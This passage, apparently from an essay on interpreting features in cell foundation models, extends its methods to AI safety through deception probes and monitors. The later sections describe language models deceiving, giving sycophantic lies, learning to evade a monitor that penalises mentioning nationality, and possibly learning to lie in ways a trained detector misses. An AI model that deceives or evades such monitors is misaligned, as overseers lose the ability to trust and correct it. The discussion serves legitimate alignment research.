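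The next step is to check whether the T-cell feature is a laboratory artefact. If it turned up only in samples from laboratories that digest tissue at body temperature, it would probably be tracking the procedure. It should reappear in cells from other laboratories, though its top genes may differ. Claye and colleagues matched features between SAEs trained on two immune atlases and found pairs with the same interpretation but few top genes in common. One pair shared no top genes, although the genes came from the same family. For scGPT, the two datasets shared only 250 input genes, so some of the differences came from the inputs.

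Two controls help show where the feature comes from. The first is the untrained network suggested earlier for cell types. If the same SAE finds the feature there too, the feature is not evidence of anything the network learned, though the group of cells could still be real. The second shuffles each gene's counts among cells with the same label and batch, which preserves each gene's typical level but removes the tendency of genes to vary together. A feature for a killing program should disappear from the shuffled data. If it survives, it probably follows a single gene such as GZMB.

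A harder test uses a measurement that the network never received, such as electrical activity for neurons, or lineage or location in the tissue for many other cells. Related T cells share a receptor, so researchers can use it to trace lineage, and gene counts don't include its full sequence. If the feature were active in only some members of most families, that would suggest the condition is a state that T cells enter and leave. If it were active in all members of some families and none of others, the cells might have inherited the condition, or they might have met the same infection. Location could help separate these explanations. If the feature were active in a family's members near infected cells but not elsewhere, inheritance alone couldn't explain it.

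The researcher can then disable genes in real CD4 and CD8 T cells, choosing candidates with Claye and colleagues' gene-swapping method, which ranks the genes that most affect a feature inside the network. If disabling a gene reduced killing in both lineages, they would share a cause of killing as well as a pattern of gene activity. If it reduced killing only in CD8 cells, the two lineages would kill through different mechanisms despite their similar RNA. If killing didn't change, the gene would be a marker of the program, not a driver. That outcome wouldn't be surprising, since Kendiukhov found little sign that Geneformer had learned which genes regulate which. Amplifying the feature inside the network is also worth doing, but it shows only how the network uses the feature.

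Finally, the researcher should ask whether the new category is good for anything. Suppose a laboratory places 2,000 T cells with target cells, records which ones kill, and sequences them:

| Group | Cells | Killed a target | Recognise class I molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD8, feature active | 600 | 540 | 600 |
| CD8, feature inactive | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| CD4, feature active | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| CD4, feature inactive | 900 | 45 | 0 |

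The feature correctly predicts whether a cell kills for 1,865 cells (93%), compared with 1,425 (71%) for the CD4 and CD8 labels. The labels correctly predict the kind of molecule a cell recognises every time, compared with 75% of the time for the feature. These results would support keeping both categories rather than replacing "CD8 T cell" with "killer T cell", because each predicts one property better than the other does.

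The laboratory sequenced the cells after they had met their targets, so the feature might reflect having killed rather than the ability to kill. Sequencing sister cells that never met a target would settle that. Researchers should also compare the feature with a simpler measure, such as the GZMB count or an existing score for genes involved in killing. If the simpler measure predicts killing just as well, the network has rediscovered a process that immunologists already knew about but the seven labels left out. That is by far the most likely outcome for this feature, and the right response would be to add a label to the dataset without revising anyone's view of T cells.

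### Features without a name

Nearly half of the features that Claye and colleagues examined had no interpretation. Discarding such features limits researchers to known biology, and giving each one the nearest available name hides the mismatch that made it interesting. Most of the tests above can be run on an unnamed feature. For example, a researcher can check whether "feature 1207" recurs across seeds and laboratories, and whether it follows lineage or location.

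People can even learn to use a concept that nobody has named. The best evidence comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught leading players concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game only by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations along which positions in the chosen continuation scored higher, at each move, than positions in the rejected ones. They favoured directions that used few activation values, to isolate a single reason for the choice.

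Fewer than 2% of these candidates passed the researchers' two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested whether a concept was new. The researchers checked whether they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from its activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. A biologist who treated every feature as a discovery would skip this kind of filtering, in a field where nobody has shown that the network is better than the experts.

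Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, although one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

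The study had four players and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves than usual. They did run a comparison on networks, and the earlier version of AlphaZero improved more after training on a concept's positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The study counted AlphaZero's move as the correct solution, which is a fair standard in chess because AlphaZero plays better than any person. Geneformer has no such record in cell biology, so a biologist who learned to recognise one of its unnamed features would still need experiments to find out whether it was worth recognising.

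If an unnamed feature proves useful, people will want a word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should coin new words for models' concepts, because familiar words encourage them to see familiar ideas. They would call the concept of a unit that responds to positive and negative reviews "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has found yet. By the same logic, the T-cell feature would be "killing_M" until it had passed the tests. They want each word to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, which rules out coining one for every feature in a large dictionary.

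Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words because, even if existing language can describe any concept given enough sentences, people can't easily combine or reuse a paragraph as they can a word such as "house". That is a good argument for short names, but a short name could just as well be an ordinary phrase with a careful definition, like the entries in the Cell Ontology. Their stronger argument is that a strange name discourages researchers from assuming they already know what a feature means. They also accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

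A later experiment shows how large that difference can be. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added an invented word to the language model Gemma and trained it to mean "answer in a single sentence", leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its list included "lack". No English speaker would expect a request for "a lack answer" to produce a short reply. Yet it cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median answer of another model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models apparently agree on a meaning that people don't share. (Both come from Google, so they may have learned it from similar data.)

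A name can also make perfect sense to people but describe the concept badly. To check for this, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues replaced each invented word with the model's own description of it and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. On average, the descriptions produced 83% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92% for the words themselves. For a word that meant "use 'like' a lot", the description produced only 32% of the change, while the word produced all of it.

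Biologists could borrow this test. Someone who thinks a feature means "equipped to kill" would write down the genes and conditions that the name implies, compute a score from that description alone, and check how well it predicts the feature's activity in new cells. If the score predicts activity in blood but not in the gut, the name covers only part of what the feature tracks. An expert's feeling that the name fits can't reveal this, because the cells that suggested the name usually fit it best.

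### What alignment plans assume

Some AI safety plans involve finding a human concept inside a model and relying on it. A monitor might raise an alarm when a "deception" feature becomes active. A more ambitious plan would locate a model's concept of what people value and train a system to pursue it. Both plans assume that the model's concept matches the human one in situations that nobody has checked.

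A mismatch matters more in the ambitious plan. Suppose a feature seems to mean "good outcome" but really tracks "looks good to the person checking", and the two differ in one situation in 1,000. A test on 100 random situations would miss the difference about 90% of the time. A monitor built on the feature would seldom be wrong in ordinary use, but a system that searches for situations that activate the feature most strongly could end up in the ones where the two differ. The attempt to steer CD4 T cells in AIDO.Cell failed in a similar way, because most cells moved closer to the target without gaining the CD8 marker.

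The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect models to learn human concepts. If deception is a natural latent, a model that predicts the relevant behaviour well should contain the concept in some form. Chess provides some support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations, although the program never saw a human game. Another chess network fits the hypothesis less well. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could identify human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. This decline doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain rival concepts, since they may keep only what helps to choose a move. But a researcher could find a match in one part of a network and miss a mismatch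 in the part that determines its behaviour.

*Rift (2026)* tested whether a probe trained on one family of language models could detect deception in others. To compare the models, it described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared examples. A probe trained on Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and the signal also carried over between languages and between different ways of prompting a lie. The optimists would predict this result, but the models may all have learned the concept from human writing.

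Other results look more like the disputes over cell types. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that "deception" covers very different things. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. They most want to detect the last kind, strategic deception, in AI systems, but it is hard to tell from a learned reflex. In one of their examples, training rewards a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises it for mentioning nationality. The model learns to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit that happened to earn rewards.

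A detector trained on reflexive deception might miss planned deception, just as a rule based on appearance can't distinguish jellyfish striated muscle from vertebrate striated muscle. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Role-play makes labeling harder, because a model told to play a liar may not be trying to make anyone believe anything false.

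Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report the closest parallel to the T-cell case in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in five areas, including logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one area worked well on the others, but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. On those lies, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5. But a single probe trained on all the areas and kinds of lie together did well on every one. After removing the general directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues found other directions that worked in one area and almost nowhere else.

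So a model can have a general concept of truth and several narrower ones, much as a network can represent both "T cell" and "CD8 T cell". The examples in the training set determine which of them a researcher finds. Steering a smaller model along the narrow directions raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions that come from factual data. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a feature good enough for monitoring is also good enough for control.

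One of Ying and colleagues' tests also shows that a probe's score depends on how the examples are labelled. They asked a model to pretend to be dishonest and then counted its true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. Many people wouldn't call a true statement a lie under any instructions. A probe marked wrong on these examples may be tracking literal truth correctly but scored against a debatable definition of lying. Ying and colleagues also count sycophancy as lying, whereas Smith and colleagues set it aside because ordinary tests of behaviour can reveal it.

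Some failures are too large to be explained by differences in definition. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested one probe on several kinds of lie. Its AUROC was 0.84 when a model tried to convince users of something false about itself, such as that it was human, but 0.13 when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A score that far below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranked the lies as more honest than the truth. Perhaps it had learned to detect invented claims, which a flat denial doesn't contain. Probes trained separately on each kind of lie, using the model's activations after a follow-up question, scored 1.00 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect both. The first probe had learned a different category from the one its name implied.

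Comparing the directions of probes can also mislead, because two probes can point in different directions and still sort the same examples alike. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks (2025)* found that most probes trained on different tasks pointed in quite different directions, which suggests that models have no shared concept of truth. But probes may differ mainly along coordinates where the activations barely vary. Suppose activations vary 10,000 times less along the second of two coordinates than along the first. Probes with weights of (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, yet they rank nearly all examples in the same order. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56%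 for ordinary cosine similarity.

Names can also mislead researchers searching for the right feature. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models (2026)* uses a close relative of the SAE and reports features with labels such as "secret", "confidentiality and secrecy" and "reveal". These labels don't necessarily indicate deception, since a bank that keeps a customer's details confidential isn't deceiving anyone. Steering the features to see whether deceptive behaviour changes, as the study did, is a better test than reading the labels. Even then, a feature for secrecy could affect deception without being a concept of deception, just as a feature for killing can help to predict "CD8 T cell" without being a concept of that cell type.

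The testing procedure for cells carries over to deception with some changes. Researchers can vary the seed and the method, test the feature on kinds of lie that weren't used to find it, and intervene on the feature. Unlike biologists, who destroy a cell when they sequence it, they can also run the same model many times with small changes to the prompt, for instance to see whether it stops lying when the listener is clearly sceptical. But they have no equivalent of the killing test, in which an immunologist watches a T cell kill its target, because nobody has a way to measure a model's intentions independently of both its behaviour and its activations.

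The analogy has other limits. Language models learn from human writing, so they are more likely to share our concept of deception than Geneformer is to share our concept of a CD8 T cell. But further training can change a model's concepts, whereas classifying a T cell doesn't change the cell. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in one model before it was trained as a chatbot and 0.62 afterwards, even though nobody had been trying to defeat the probes. If developers trained a model to avoid setting off a deception detector, it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses, so they would need to repeat the tests after each round of training.

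People also have more say over what counts as deception than over what T cells do. A bank that wants accurate loan summaries needs to catch misleading ones whether or not the model planned them, while someone worried about a model that hides its goals needs to know about the planning. A single "deception" feature might work for only one of these purposes. It would be safer to list the behaviours that matter for each purpose and test a detector on all of them, including some that its training examples left out. Ying and colleagues also recommend training detectors on examples as varied as possible, but warn that a new kind of lie may still go undetected.
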